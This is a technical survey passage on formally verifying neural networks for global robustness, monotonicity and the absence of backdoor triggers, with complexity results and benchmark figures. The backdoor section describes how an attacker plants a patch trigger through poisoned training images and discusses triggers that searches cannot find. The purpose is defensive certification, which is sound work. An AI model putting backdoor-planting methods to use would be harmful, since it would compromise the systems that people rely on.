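No classifier with real-valued inputs and at least two classes can be robust everywhere, because some inputs always lie next to a decision boundary. Researchers therefore restrict the robustness claim to inputs that the network classifies with enough confidence. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) defines confidence as the gap between the two highest outputs. Its verifier, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest gap at which no allowed change to an input can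 alter the classification. VHAGaR tightens upper and lower bounds on this gap as it runs, so it can report valid bounds even if it runs out of time.

VHAGaR encodes both copies of the network as a mixed-integer program and shrinks the search in two ways. It computes how units in one copy constrain units in the other, and it uses attacks to find confident inputs that a change can still push into another class. In tests on image classifiers with a three-hour limit, the average gap between its upper and lower bounds was 1.9. Marabou, a general-purpose verifier, left an average gap of 154.7 and was about 130 times slower. The mixed-integer program alone was 79 times slower than the full tool, so most of the speed came from the two additions.

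Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested when blackening a square of 3 by 3 pixels in the centre of an image could make a network read a 2 as a 3. VHAGaR found the exact threshold within three hours, while the plain mixed-integer program left a gap of 10.1 and Marabou left a gap of 86.6. They also estimated the threshold from sampled images but got only about a third of the true value, so relying on that estimate would have meant trusting many classifications without justification.

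### Carrying the difference through the layers

Another approach is to bound the difference between the runs at every layer, as in the comparison of h₁, h₂ and h₃ above. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) presents TwoSafe, a verifier based on this idea. A zonotope is the set of points that can be reached from a centre by moving limited distances in fixed directions. TwoSafe uses one zonotope for each run and a third for the difference.

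The starting zonotopes must cover exactly the pairs of inputs that the claim allows. For inputs x and y between 0 and 1 that differ by at most 0.1, TwoSafe uses

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and y = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

where a, b and c each range from −1 to 1. The shared term a moves both inputs together. The terms b and c move them apart, but never by more than 0.1, since x − y = 0.05(b − c). The simpler choice of letting x and y vary independently would include pairs that differ by as much as 1.

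Tracking the difference between the two runs gives a tighter bound on that difference at each unstable unit. Suppose the sum entering a ReLU unit can be anything from −1 to 1 in each run, but differs between the runs by at most 0.1. Bounding each run separately puts both outputs between 0 and 1, which allows them to differ by up to 1. Because a ReLU never enlarges a difference, tracking the difference shows that the outputs differ by at most 0.1.

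TwoSafe measures confidence as a probability that it calculates from the outputs. The standard claim is that if the network gives an input a probability above a threshold τ, every input within ε gets the same class. Athavale and colleagues tested thresholds from 0.6 to 0.99 with a limit of two hours. They compared TwoSafe with an earlier verifier that gives Marabou a plain two-copy encoding, and whose published tests had used at most 15 ReLU units. For ε = 0.001, the lowest thresholds that TwoSafe certified were these:

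| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | Lowest τ certified | Time for TwoSafe | Plain two-copy verifier at the same τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school outcomes | 4 | 7 | 0.6 | 1.3 s | Proved in 2.2 s |
| Particle classification | 16 | 80 | 0.9 | 0.7 s | Invalid counterexample |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.7 | 6,742 s | No answer in two hours |
| Activity recognition | 561 | 500 | 0.6 | 1.4 s | Out of memory |

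The network with the most units was among the quickest to certify, and TwoSafe needed no splits for it. Its developers had trained it with a penalty on large weights, which is known to make other verification problems easier. ACAS Xu has fewer units but six hidden layers, so bounding errors can build up more.

Requiring higher confidence makes the proof easier because it excludes more inputs. On ACAS Xu, TwoSafe timed out at τ = 0.6, took 6,742 seconds at τ = 0.7, and took 182 seconds at τ = 0.99. A larger ε makes the proof harder. On the activity-recognition network with τ = 0.6, the proof took 1.4 seconds at ε = 0.001 but exhausted 32 GB of memory at ε = 0.01.

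Athavale and colleagues also propose a weaker claim, which requires agreement only if the network is confident about both inputs. Suppose the network classifies a picture as a dog with 95% confidence but, after a small change, classifies it as a cat with 60% confidence. With a threshold of 80%, this violates the standard claim but not the weaker one. The weaker claim is enough if the system rejects every answer below the threshold. On the activity-recognition network with ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.9, TwoSafe proved the weaker claim in 11 seconds but timed out on the standard one.

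The ACAS Xu certificates may be less informative than they look. If no allowed input reaches the required confidence, the certified property holds trivially. TwoSafe found sufficiently confident inputs for the other three networks, but not for ACAS Xu. The certificates also cover only part of that network's input space, a box in which three of the five input variables can vary only slightly.

### Comparing two ACAS Xu networks

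The 2026 competition included a benchmark called isomorphic_acasxu_2026, which exists only in the new VNN-LIB 2.0 format. Its designers had not yet described it when Ladner and colleagues published the results. In that format, "isomorphic" networks have the same structure but may have different weights, so each problem probably compares two ACAS Xu networks. Separately trained networks would hardly ever agree exactly, which suggests that the true claims either allow some tolerance or concern nearly identical networks.

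The benchmark had 50 problems with an average limit of about 100 seconds, close to the 116 seconds for the older problems on single ACAS Xu networks. The four tools with results were less successful on the new problems, except for α,β-CROWN:

| Tool | Single-network problems solved | Two-network problems solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 of 186 | 50 of 50 | 46 | 4 |
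| PyRAT | 186 of 186 | 40 of 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 186 of 186 | 38 of 50 | 34 | 4 |
| CORA | 184 of 186 | 32 of 50 | 28 | 4 |

The second network may not account for the whole drop, because the specifications also differ. Still, α,β-CROWN's result shows that comparing two networks of this size can be practical.

### Why all inputs cost more than one neighbourhood

Local robustness, global robustness with a confidence threshold and insensitivity within δ are all stated with a single "for every", but local robustness usually takes far less computation. In a small box around one input, most units are stable. Over the whole input space, many more units switch between on and off, and each of them appears in both copies of the network. Two copies of an ACAS Xu network have 600 ReLU units in total.

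Splitting is also less effective for pairs of inputs. To certify an output bound, a verifier can cut an input's range at 0.5 and check each half separately. Checking pairs this way would miss x = 0.49 and y = 0.51, which are close together but in different halves. TwoSafe therefore splits its zonotopes into slightly overlapping parts. For the weaker claim on ACAS Xu, it made 2,838 splits at τ = 0.99 and 168,798 at τ = 0.6, which took nearly two hours.

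The number of classes also matters more for claims about all inputs than for local claims. A local claim fixes the original class, so a verifier needs 199 comparisons for a network with 200 classes. A claim about all inputs does not fix it, so the verifier may have to rule out all 200 × 199 = 39,800 changes from one class to another.

Certifying insensitivity to a single input takes less of this work. Only units that depend on s can differ between the copies, and if the weights on s are small, the differences may stay small throughout the network. An engineer could also remove s from the inputs, which guarantees the exact claim without a verifier.

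A claim about all inputs can also fail on inputs that don't matter in practice. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that such a claim covers meaningless noise as well as real images, because there is generally no formal description of a meaningful input. A verifier may therefore spend hours on inputs that no camera would produce and return one of them as a counterexample.

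## Monotonicity

An engineer can delete the sender's name from the message scorer's inputs but must keep references to weapons, because they ought to affect the score. Such an input should usually move the score in only one direction. Wurm notes that regulators demand this in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises.

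### One input, several inputs, one point

A network N is monotone in input i over a set A of allowed inputs if

for every x and x′ in A that differ only in input i, with x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ: N(x′) ≥ N(x).

A function is monotone in several inputs jointly if raising any combination of them never lowers the output. When A is a box, certifying each input separately is enough, because x can be raised to x′ one input at a time without leaving the box. For other shapes, separate certification may not be enough. Suppose t and w are equal in every allowed message. Then no two allowed messages differ in t alone or in w alone, so both one-input claims hold trivially, even for 2 − t − w, which falls whenever t and w rise together.

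A local version of the claim fixes one point x and requires that no allowed increase from x lowers the output. Since N(x) is a known number, the claim is an ordinary output bound on a single copy of the network. The 2026 competition included claims like this about networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. These claims covered shifts of 5% to 20% from a given measurement. Ladner and colleagues report that seven tools solved all 62 problems in this set, which also contains robustness and range claims.

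### A drop that tests miss

Consider a network with one input between 0 and 1:

N(t) = ReLU(t) − 2·ReLU(t − 0.9).

Up to t = 0.9, the second unit is off and N(t) = t. Beyond that point, N(t) = 1.8 − t, so the output falls from 0.9 to 0.8 as t rises to 1. Tests at 0, 0.5 and 1 give 0, 0.5 and 0.8, so the network looks monotone. Six evenly spaced tests also miss the drop, because the output is 0.8 at both t = 0.8 and t = 1. A random pair of inputs reveals the drop 2% of the time, so 100 random pairs would miss it about 13% of the time.

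The local claim at t = 0.5 is true for this network, since no larger t gives an output below 0.5. A local certificate only compares outputs with the output at one point, so it does not rule out a drop between two other points.

### Why the claim is co-NP-complete

The form of the claim already places monotonicity in co-NP. To show that it is also co-NP-hard, Wurm reuses the network g from the previous section, which is 0 everywhere if a logical formula is contradictory and otherwise reaches 1 for some input z. The proof adds an input t between 0 and 1 and computes

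N(z, t) = ReLU(g(z) − t).

If g(z) = 0, the output is ReLU(−t) = 0 for every t, which counts as monotone. If g(z) is a positive number c, the output is c at t = 0 and falls to 0 at t = c. The network is therefore monotone in t exactly when g is zero everywhere, that is, when the formula is contradictory. The subtraction happens inside the last ReLU because outputs in this kind of network cannot be negative.

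In the worst case, certifying that the output never drops by more than δ is just as hard as certifying that it never drops at all, for any δ below 1. If the formula is satisfiable, some z gives g(z) = 1, and the output then falls from 1 to 0.

Certifying monotonicity is ∀ℝ-hard for networks with sigmoid units. According to Wurm, this is why monotonicity checkers either handle only piecewise linear networks or give up completeness. Another, simpler reason may be that mixed-integer linear programs, a common tool for such checks, can describe only piecewise linear networks exactly.

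### Scores, verdicts and extracted rules

For about 30 years, researchers have written algorithms that extract readable rules from networks, such as "if this input is large and that one is small, the output is large". Many of these algorithms rely on random sampling or approximation, so their rules can be false. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) interprets such rules as monotonicity claims and asks how hard they are to verify.

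A rule of this kind contains a matrix A, and input y counts as "more" than input x when Ax ≤ Ay in every row. For the message scorer, the single row (1, 1, 0) compares messages by their total evidence, t + w, and lets s differ between them. Adding the rows (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1) keeps s fixed, because the first stops it from falling and the second stops it from rising. If A contains only such paired rows for the public inputs, the rule applies in both directions and forces N(x) = N(y), so exact non-interference is a special case of monotonicity in this general sense.

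Wurm separates rules about the score from rules about the verdict. A verdict rule requires only that if x falls in a certain class, so must every y that counts as more than x. The message scorer violates the score rule for w but satisfies the verdict rule, since more references to weapons never change the verdict from "dangerous" to "safe". For t of at least 0.75, a message is dangerous once w reaches 3 − 3t. For smaller t, it is dangerous once w reaches 1.5 − t, if w ever gets that high.

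An engineer who uses only the verdict might accept that, but whether the rule holds depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 instead of 1, raising w from 0 to 0.5 at t = 0.5 does turn "dangerous" into "safe". A score is monotone exactly when the verdict is monotone at every threshold. Wurm uses this to translate score rules into verdict rules. The threshold becomes an extra input, which the network copies to a second output, and two more rows in A keep it fixed.

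Verifying either kind of rule is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. The same is true of the paper's three other types of rule, whose conditions are ranges for single inputs, linear inequalities, or a count of how many conditions on a list hold.

It is much easier to check whether a set of monotonicity rules is consistent, meaning that some network could obey all of them. Wurm reports that this problem is in P for monotonicity rules but co-NP-hard for the other three types. However, a constant network obeys every monotonicity rule, so such rules cannot contradict one another, and the check gives no information about the network an engineer has.

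Labelled examples can conflict with monotonicity. If an expert labels one message dangerous and another safe, but the safe one has higher t and higher w, no monotone scorer can match both labels. Finding all such pairs among 10,000 examples takes about 50 million comparisons, which a computer can do quickly, so a developer can check for conflicts before training.

### Checking the slope

A verifier can avoid the second copy of the network by looking at slopes. A ReLU network is linear within each region, so its slope in t is constant there. Over a box, the network is monotone in t exactly when this slope is at least 0 in every region that takes up some volume of the box. For a network with one hidden layer and a plain sum as its output, the slope is

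Σⱼ aⱼ cⱼ zⱼ,

where cⱼ is the weight from t to hidden unit j, aⱼ is the weight from that unit to the output, and zⱼ is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Xingchao Liu and colleagues used mixed-integer programming to check the sign of the slope in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020). The solver looks for the lowest slope among the on-off patterns that some allowed input produces.

In the example with the drop, the slope is z₁ − 2z₂. Its lowest value over all on/off patterns is −2, with only the second unit on, but no t produces that pattern. The lowest slope that occurs is −1, beyond t = 0.9, and it refutes the claim.

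Using only one copy of the network avoids squaring the number of possible on-off patterns. The formula gets more complicated in deeper networks, because the slope multiplies on-off variables from different layers. One way to avoid this is to check the network in blocks of a few layers, since a chain of monotone blocks is monotone. This method is sound but incomplete. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − t) equals t on the range from 0 to 1, but it is made of two decreasing steps, so a check that split it between them would fail.

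Slopes are also a poor way to express how large a drop is acceptable. If the bend in the example moves from 0.9 to 0.999, the output drops by only 0.001, which may not matter, but the lowest slope is still −1. To certify that no drop exceeds some δ, a verifier generally has to compare pairs of inputs.

### Making a network monotone

Most trained networks will fail an exact check somewhere, so developers usually have to change the training or the architecture. In counterexample-guided training, a verifier searches for a pair of inputs that breaks monotonicity, the developer trains the network further on that pair, and the process repeats. This loop produces a certificate only when a sound verifier proves that no counterexample is left. Training may make that proof easier, but the proof is still required. Wurm's description of the method as replacing a co-NP-complete check with an incremental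 search therefore overstates the benefit if the aim is a certificate.

The choice of architecture can make monotonicity easy to certify. If every weight on every path from the input t to the output is zero or positive, a ReLU network is monotone in t, because ReLU is non-decreasing and so is a sum of non-decreasing terms with nonnegative weights. Anyone can verify this by reading the weights, in time proportional to their number, even for a very large network.

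Such a network can represent fewer functions than an unconstrained one. With ReLU units and no negative weights on these paths, the slope in t can only stay the same or increase as t grows. Many risks instead rise quickly at first and then level off, like min(2t, 1) for t between 0 and 1. If a network of this kind stays within e of that function everywhere, its output at t = ½ is at least 1 − e. Because its slope never decreases, that output is also at most the average of its outputs at 0 and 1, which is at most ½ + e. So e is at least 0.25, however many units the network has. Adding units that level off, such as min(u, 1), removes this restriction and keeps the network monotone.

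Another method is to add a multiple of the input to the output. If the output's slope in w is never below −1, adding w raises the slope to at least 0 everywhere. This makes the message scorer monotone, but a message with t = 0 and w = 1 then scores 1 instead of 0, so the system flags a message that mentions weapons without any threat. Deleting h₂ also makes the scorer monotone, but it causes the opposite error, because a message with t = 1 and w = 0 then scores 0 and passes as safe.

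The most faithful repair is to replace each message's score with the highest score the network gives to any message with the same t and s and at most as many references to weapons. The new score is monotone in w by definition. For the toy network, it equals the larger of t and the old score, and it changes no verdict at the threshold of 1. But in a large network, every prediction would require an exact maximisation, which is as hard in the worst case as certifying an output bound.

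### Monotonicity in the 2026 competition

The 2026 competition had a monotonicity benchmark, monotonic_acasxu_2026, with 50 problems on 31 ACAS Xu networks and an average time limit of about 100 seconds per problem. Every claim in it was false. The table uses results from Ladner and colleagues to compare this benchmark with the other two sets of problems on ACAS Xu networks.

| Problems | Number | Proved | Refuted | Tools that solved all |
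|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds on one network | 186 | 139 | 47 | 3 |
| Comparison of two networks | 50 | 46 | 4 | 1 |
| Monotonicity | 50 | 0 | 50 | 4 |

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, found all 50 counterexamples, and CORA found 47. NNV begins by trying a fixed number of sample inputs, and it had failed to prove nine of the 139 true bounds on single networks. Its perfect result here suggests that the violations were easy to find. A program that only searched for counterexamples and never proved anything could have earned full marks.

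The benchmark therefore does not measure how long it takes to prove monotonicity on ACAS Xu. It suggests that networks of this kind often fail the exact claim, though perhaps by very little. Some of the claims may also have been unreasonable. The designers have not yet described which inputs and outputs they chose, and there is no reason, for example, that the score for a left turn should rise steadily with the other aircraft's bearing.

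Another benchmark, NN4Sys, includes true claims. It covers networks used inside computer systems, for example to predict how many rows a database query will return. The benchmark combines monotonicity claims with limits on the prediction error, for networks of 33,000 to 37 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 claims, Vibecheck 184, PyRAT 163 and SuperSimple 26. The totals do not separate the two kinds of claim, but they show that complete verifiers can prove monotonicity for some networks much larger than the ACAS Xu networks.

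### When a score should be monotone

The case for monotonicity is strongest when someone might manipulate an input. In the toy scorer, a sender can lower the score of a half-threatening message by mentioning weapons. If a score is monotone in every feature that a sender can add, padding a message can never lower it. But innocent context cannot lower it either. Threatening words in a message about a video game are usually harmless, and a scorer that cannot lower the score for that context will raise more false alarms.

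Monotonicity is the wrong requirement for some inputs. High and low body temperatures are both dangerous, so a good medical risk score has to fall and then rise as temperature increases. An engineer can still certify monotonicity above 37 °C, or replace the input with its distance from normal temperature.

Whether monotonicity is the right requirement also depends on what the score is supposed to predict. Suppose a hospital sends every pneumonia patient with asthma straight to intensive care, and these patients then die less often than others. A network should give them a lower risk if it predicts deaths under current treatment, but not if the hospital uses it to decide who needs intensive care, because their low death rate depends on that care. For the second use, it would be right to require that asthma never lower the predicted risk, even though this would reduce accuracy on the hospital's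 records.

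## Absence of triggers

A monotone network can still have a trigger. If the message scorer's output were only 2h₁, more threatening language or more references to weapons would never lower the score. But overwriting t with 0 would give every message a score of 0 and the verdict "safe".

A backdoor is a weakness deliberately planted in a neural network. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) describes how an attacker can plant a trigger by adding a small white square to a corner of, say, 20% of the training images and giving them all the same target label. The trained network works normally on ordinary images but assigns the target label to almost any image with the square.

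Wurm's definition starts from a set A of allowed inputs, a target class j, the input positions that the attacker may overwrite (the patch), and a finite alphabet of values to write there. Let x[τ] be the input x with the pattern τ written over the patch. A trigger exists if

there is a τ such that, for every x in A, the network assigns x[τ] to class j.

The definition does not mention training or intent, so a trigger that arose by accident counts too. A network that assigns every input to class j also trivially has a trigger.

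### Similar claims with different costs

Small changes to the definition alter both what a certificate guarantees and how hard it is to obtain:

| Claim | Form | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern forces class j on every input | For every τ there is an x | Π₂ᴾ-complete |
| No pattern ever changes an input's class to j | For every τ and every x | In co-NP |
| No pattern forces class j on 90% of inputs | For every τ, fewer than 90% of x | Requires counting |
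| No small change to one given input alters its class | For every change | co-NP-complete |

The second claim is stronger than the first if at least one allowed input belongs to another class, because that input then resists every pattern. It is also easier to decide in the worst case, since its quantifiers don't alternate. However, it is usually false for ordinary networks. In the message scorer, an attacker who controls w has no trigger, because a message with t = 1 stays dangerous. But the borderline message with t = 0.5 and w = 1 refutes the second claim, because overwriting w with 0 lowers its score from exactly 1 to 0.5.

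The first claim has the opposite weakness, because a pattern that fails on even one unusual input doesn't violate it. Planted triggers are rarely perfect. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), a smiley-face patch made a network label 95.8% of images as bullfrogs, and a clownfish patch made it label 93.3% as albatrosses. Neither patch meets the exact definition of a trigger. The third claim would cover both, but deciding it requires counting inputs, which adds another difficulty.

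The last claim in the table is local robustness, which is a special case of having no input-specific triggers. If the trigger pattern may depend on the input, the perturbation in an adversarial example is a trigger for that input. Pham and Sun therefore expect the general problem to be much more complicated, and they leave it out.

Some backdoors don't fit any of these claims. One network in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* learned to label every image that naturally contains a fork as a cicada. A specification ruling this out would need a formal description of a fork. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) also points out that robustness certificates don't protect against backdoors that respond to an image's content or to physical objects.

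### Why the problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete

Wurm proves that deciding whether a trigger exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for ReLU networks, so certifying that none exists is Π₂ᴾ-complete. The form of the existence claim already places the problem in Σ₂ᴾ, so the proof only has to show that it is Σ₂ᴾ-hard.

The proof of hardness starts from a standard Σ₂ᴾ-complete problem. Given a logical formula whose variables are divided into two groups, u and v, is there a choice of u that makes the formula false for every v? The formula consists of m clauses that must all be true. The proof reuses the network M from the section on insensitivity, which adds up the values of the clauses:

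1. The network has one input for each variable. If u is fixed at values of 0 and 1, the highest possible M is m when some v makes every clause true, and at most m − 1 when none does.
2. The first output is M and the second is always m − ½. The network picks the class with the higher output.
3. The patch covers the inputs for u, the alphabet contains only 0 and 1, and the target is the second class.

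A pattern is then a trigger exactly when no v can make all the clauses true.

For the formula "(a or b) and (not a or b)", the second output is 1.5. If the attacker controls b, setting b = 0 leaves the clauses "a" and "not a". They cannot both be true, so M is at most 1 and b = 0 is a trigger. If the attacker controls a instead, an input with b = 1 makes both clauses true for either value of a, so there is no trigger.

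A closely related problem about explaining networks was already known to be this hard. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) studies whether some k values of a given input are enough to determine its classification, whatever the other values are. Deciding this is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for multilayer networks but in P for a single unit. In this problem, one chooses which positions of the input to hold at their given values, whereas an attacker with a patch chooses new values for given positions.

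### Why robustness queries are not enough

Wurm shows that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, a method cannot be complete if it searches for triggers with only polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier.

Each call answers a co-NP question. The class Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time if it gets the answer to each such question in one step. The program can swap "yes" and "no" at the end, so if a problem is in Δ₂ᴾ, so is its opposite. If trigger detection were in Δ₂ᴾ, every problem in Σ₂ᴾ would be too, and so would every problem in Π₂ᴾ. Σ₂ᴾ and Π₂ᴾ would then be equal, and every higher level of the polynomial hierarchy would equal them, which most theorists consider very unlikely.

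The theorem does not rule out heuristics or methods that make exponentially many calls, such as one for each pattern. Wurm describes scanners such as Neural Cleanse as searches that test each candidate trigger, and concludes that nothing can replace the search. That is true of complete methods in the worst case, but a sound method can avoid the search on many networks.

The hardness also depends on the patch growing with the network. A patch of nine cells with two possible values each allows 512 patterns, however many units the network has. A certificate that none of them is a trigger only needs to list, for each pattern, one input on which it fails. Anyone can check the list by running the network 512 times.

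### How many patterns there are

Larger alphabets make it infeasible to list every pattern. A 3×3 patch fits on a 28×28 image in 26 × 26 = 676 positions. The table shows how long trying every pattern on one input would take at a billion network runs per second. Tokens are the words or parts of words that language models read.

| Patch | Patterns | Time to try each once |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3, black and white, one position | 512 | Less than a microsecond |
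| 3×3, black and white, any position | 346,112 | 0.3 milliseconds |
| 3×3, 256 grey levels, one position | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 150,000 years |
| 3×3, 256 grey levels, any position | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 100 million years |
| Five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10²⁵ | 300 million years |

A verifier can check all 4.7 × 10²¹ grey patterns at a position at once by letting each of the nine pixels range from black to white, as in an output bound. Whether this works depends on how tight the verifier's bounds are.

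### A short list of inputs

A network has no trigger if every pattern fails on at least one input, which can differ from pattern to pattern. A certifier can avoid this alternation of "for every" and "there exists" by choosing a few inputs in advance and proving that every pattern fails on at least one of them. This claim implies that no trigger exists, and it is in co-NP because it has a single "for every".

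Sometimes one input is enough, such as the message with t = 1 when the attacker controls w. In other cases, no single input resists every pattern. Suppose a network has one ordinary input x and one patch input v, each 0 or 1, and gives the target class exactly when v = x. The patch v = 0 fails only on x = 1, and v = 1 fails only on x = 0, so the list must contain both values of x.

In the worst case, no short list of inputs is enough to rule out every trigger pattern. If every network without triggers had such a list, the absence of triggers could be stated as "there is a short list of inputs such that every pattern fails on at least one of them". That would put the problem in Σ₂ᴾ, which would again collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

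Some short list of inputs rules out every pattern if each pattern fails often enough. Suppose each of the 3.2 × 10²⁴ grey patterns fails on at least 10% of inputs. A given pattern then works on all N randomly drawn inputs with probability at most 0.9ᴺ. With N = 536, the expected number of patterns that work on the whole list is at most 3.2 × 10²⁴ × 0.9⁵³⁶, or about 0.95. Since this is below 1, some list of 536 inputs rules out every pattern.

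The worst cases therefore involve patterns that fail only on rare inputs. Someone worried about attacks would want to treat such a pattern as a trigger anyway, so the exact definition is hard to decide partly because it draws a distinction that hardly matters in practice. Proving that a given list works can still take a lot of computation, because the proof covers hundreds of copies of the network.

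### Pham and Sun's certifier

Pham and Sun built an early certifier on this idea. An earlier method by other researchers added random noise during training, but it worked only for two-pixel triggers on a toy network with two labels. Pham and Sun's program takes a finished network, a target label and a batch of images, and examines each position of the patch in turn:

1. It lets the covered pixels of one image take any value from 0 to 1, and uses bound propagation to find linear conditions that they must meet to produce the target label.
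2. If no pixel values can meet the conditions for this image, the image resists every pattern, and the program moves on to the next position.
3. If every image is vulnerable on its own, the program combines their conditions, requiring the same pattern on all of them. If a solver finds that the combined conditions have no solution, the position is safe.
4. If there is a solution, it may exist only because the bounds are loose. The program tests the pattern on the real network and, if it fails, searches for a working trigger by numerical optimisation.

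The batch is safe if every position is safe. This verdict proves that no pattern works on every image in the batch, and therefore that no trigger works on every input.

Pham and Sun tested 51 networks trained on clean MNIST images, with a 3×3 patch, ten target labels and the first 100 test images. They left out images that the network misclassified or already gave the target label. The program proved 455 of the 510 claims (89%), including all 60 about the six largest networks. The average time per label ranged from 14 seconds to almost six hours for the small networks, and from under six minutes to almost four hours for the larger ones.

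A network could pass this test and still have a trigger that works on 99% of images. To rule out imperfect triggers, Pham and Sun repeat the check on random batches of K images. If a trigger works on a share θ of all images, it works on a whole batch with probability at least θᴷ, so at most a share 1 − θᴷ of the batches can be safe. With K = 5 and θ = 0.9, this limit is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If clearly more than 41% of batches are safe, a trigger that works on 90% of images probably doesn't exist.

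The program decides when to stop with a sequential test. After each batch, it updates the relative likelihood of two hypotheses, that 40% of batches are safe and that 42% are. Each safe batch multiplies the likelihood ratio of the 40% hypothesis to the 42% hypothesis by about 0.952, and any other batch multiplies it by about 1.034. The program accepts that there is no trigger once the ratio falls to about 0.01. This takes at least 95 batches, even if all of them are safe, since 0.952⁹⁵ is just below 0.01.

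On a network with three hidden layers of ten ReLU units, the test for label 0 stopped after exactly 95 rounds, so every batch must have been safe. Label 8 took 98 rounds, label 3 took 100, label 5 took 117 and label 2 took 188. About 55 of the 188 batches for label 2 must not have been proved safe, but the other 133 were enough.

Pham and Sun ran this test on six networks with four settings and ten labels each, 240 tasks in all. Each task had a time limit of two hours for networks with three hidden layers and ten hours for those with five. The table gives the average time per label for three of the networks. Tanh is an S-shaped activation function.

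| K | θ | Share of batches that must be safe | ReLU, 3 layers of 10 | ReLU, 5 layers of 50 | Tanh, 5 layers of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | Over 41% | 32 min | 342 min | 600 min |
| 10 | 0.9 | Over 65% | 47 min | 494 min | 600 min |
| 5 | 0.8 | Over 67% | 56 min | 552 min | 600 min |
| 10 | 0.8 | Over 89% | 69 min | 600 min | 600 min |

An average of 600 minutes means the program ran out of time on every label. The program did best with K = 5 and θ = 0.9, clearing three networks for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. Ruling out weaker triggers took longer because more of the batches had to be safe.

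The verdict on each batch is proved, but the conclusion about a 90% success rate is statistical, with error rates that Pham and Sun set to 1%. That conclusion applies only to images like those in the test set and to one kind of patch. For a trigger of another shape, an engineer can certify a larger square that contains it, which is sound but may be inconclusive. For a backdoor that affects only one class of images, the batches must come from that class.

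### Triggers that nobody planted

In one small tanh network trained on clean data, Pham and Sun's program found triggers for labels 2 and 5 that worked on at least 80% of the test images. Pham and Sun suggest that these are universal adversarial perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network on most inputs even though nobody planted them.

Researchers in TrojAI, a US programme on detecting backdoors, looked for the same effect by optimising patches on road-sign images to resemble the polygons that attackers had used as triggers in other networks (*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, 2026). The report calls such a patch a "natural vulnerability" if it has a high success rate on a clean network, since it acts just like a planted trigger.

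Triggers can arise by accident, so finding one does not prove sabotage. This complicates an investigator's work more than that of an engineer who wants a certificate, because an attacker can exploit an accidental trigger too.

Planted triggers were easy to find in Pham and Sun's experiments. They trained 45 networks on data in which 20% of the images had a white square in one corner. The program recovered a trigger from 33 of them, in 50 seconds on average, and each was the exact square they had planted. In the other 12, the attack had failed. The triggers were simple, and the program searched using images on which they were known to work. However, cryptographers have constructed backdoors that, under standard assumptions, no efficient search can find.

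### One small change shared by many inputs

Most later certifiers deal with a different kind of trigger, a small change δ that the attacker adds to the whole input instead of overwriting part of it. In *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023) ask how many images in a batch are guaranteed to remain correctly classified, whichever single δ the attacker adds to all of them.

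Certifying each image separately is valid but often pessimistic. Suppose a network classifies an image correctly when its margin is positive, and two images have margins 0.05 + δ and 0.05 − δ, where δ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Each margin can fall to −0.05, so neither image is robust. But the margins average 0.05 for every δ, so at least one is always positive, and no single δ can fool the network on both images.

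Zeng and colleagues compute a linear bound on each margin and use a mixed-integer solver to find the δ for which the network misclassifies the most images. The number of binary variables depends on the number of images and classes but not on the size of the network. On one MNIST network with changes of up to 6/255, this method raised the certified accuracy from 69% to 79%. On the largest MNIST network with changes of up to 8/255, the certified accuracy remained at zero because the linear bounds were too loose.

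Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, tighten the bounds for several images together. Their verifier, RACoon, searches for the best weights for averages like the one above while it adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds. Its certified accuracy was up to 22 percentage points higher than that of Zeng and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10. Suresh, Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, then added branch and bound. They tested batches of 50 images with a limit of 50 minutes per batch:

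| Network | Largest change | RACoon (shared change, no splitting) | α,β-CROWN (splitting, separate changes) | RABBit (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 1/255 | 45.4% | 62.2% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10, certified training | 5/255 | 51.6% | 53.8% | 59.8% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.07 | 60.6% | 83.6% | 84.8% |

On these networks, splitting raised certified accuracy more than using the fact that all images share one change did. RABBit splits on units in individual runs, which may leave room for improvement. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) proposes splitting on the difference between the same unit's values in two runs, and describes branch and bound for relational properties as "much underexplored".

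Developers can also train networks to resist shared changes, as in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024). In tests by Suresh and colleagues, the benefit depended on the task. On MNIST with changes of up to 0.15, they certified 74.6% for a network trained this way and 63.4% for one with ordinary certified training. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, the figures were almost equal, at 83.6% and 84.0%.

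None of this helps much against a bright patch. A white square can change a pixel by the full 255 steps, and a certificate that allowed every pixel to change that much would have to hold for every possible image. Zeng and colleagues found that their certified accuracy did not differ between clean networks and networks with such a backdoor. A specification for patches has to limit which pixels change, as Pham and Sun's does, rather than how much they change. RABBit's developers also say that it does not scale to networks trained on very large datasets such as ImageNet.

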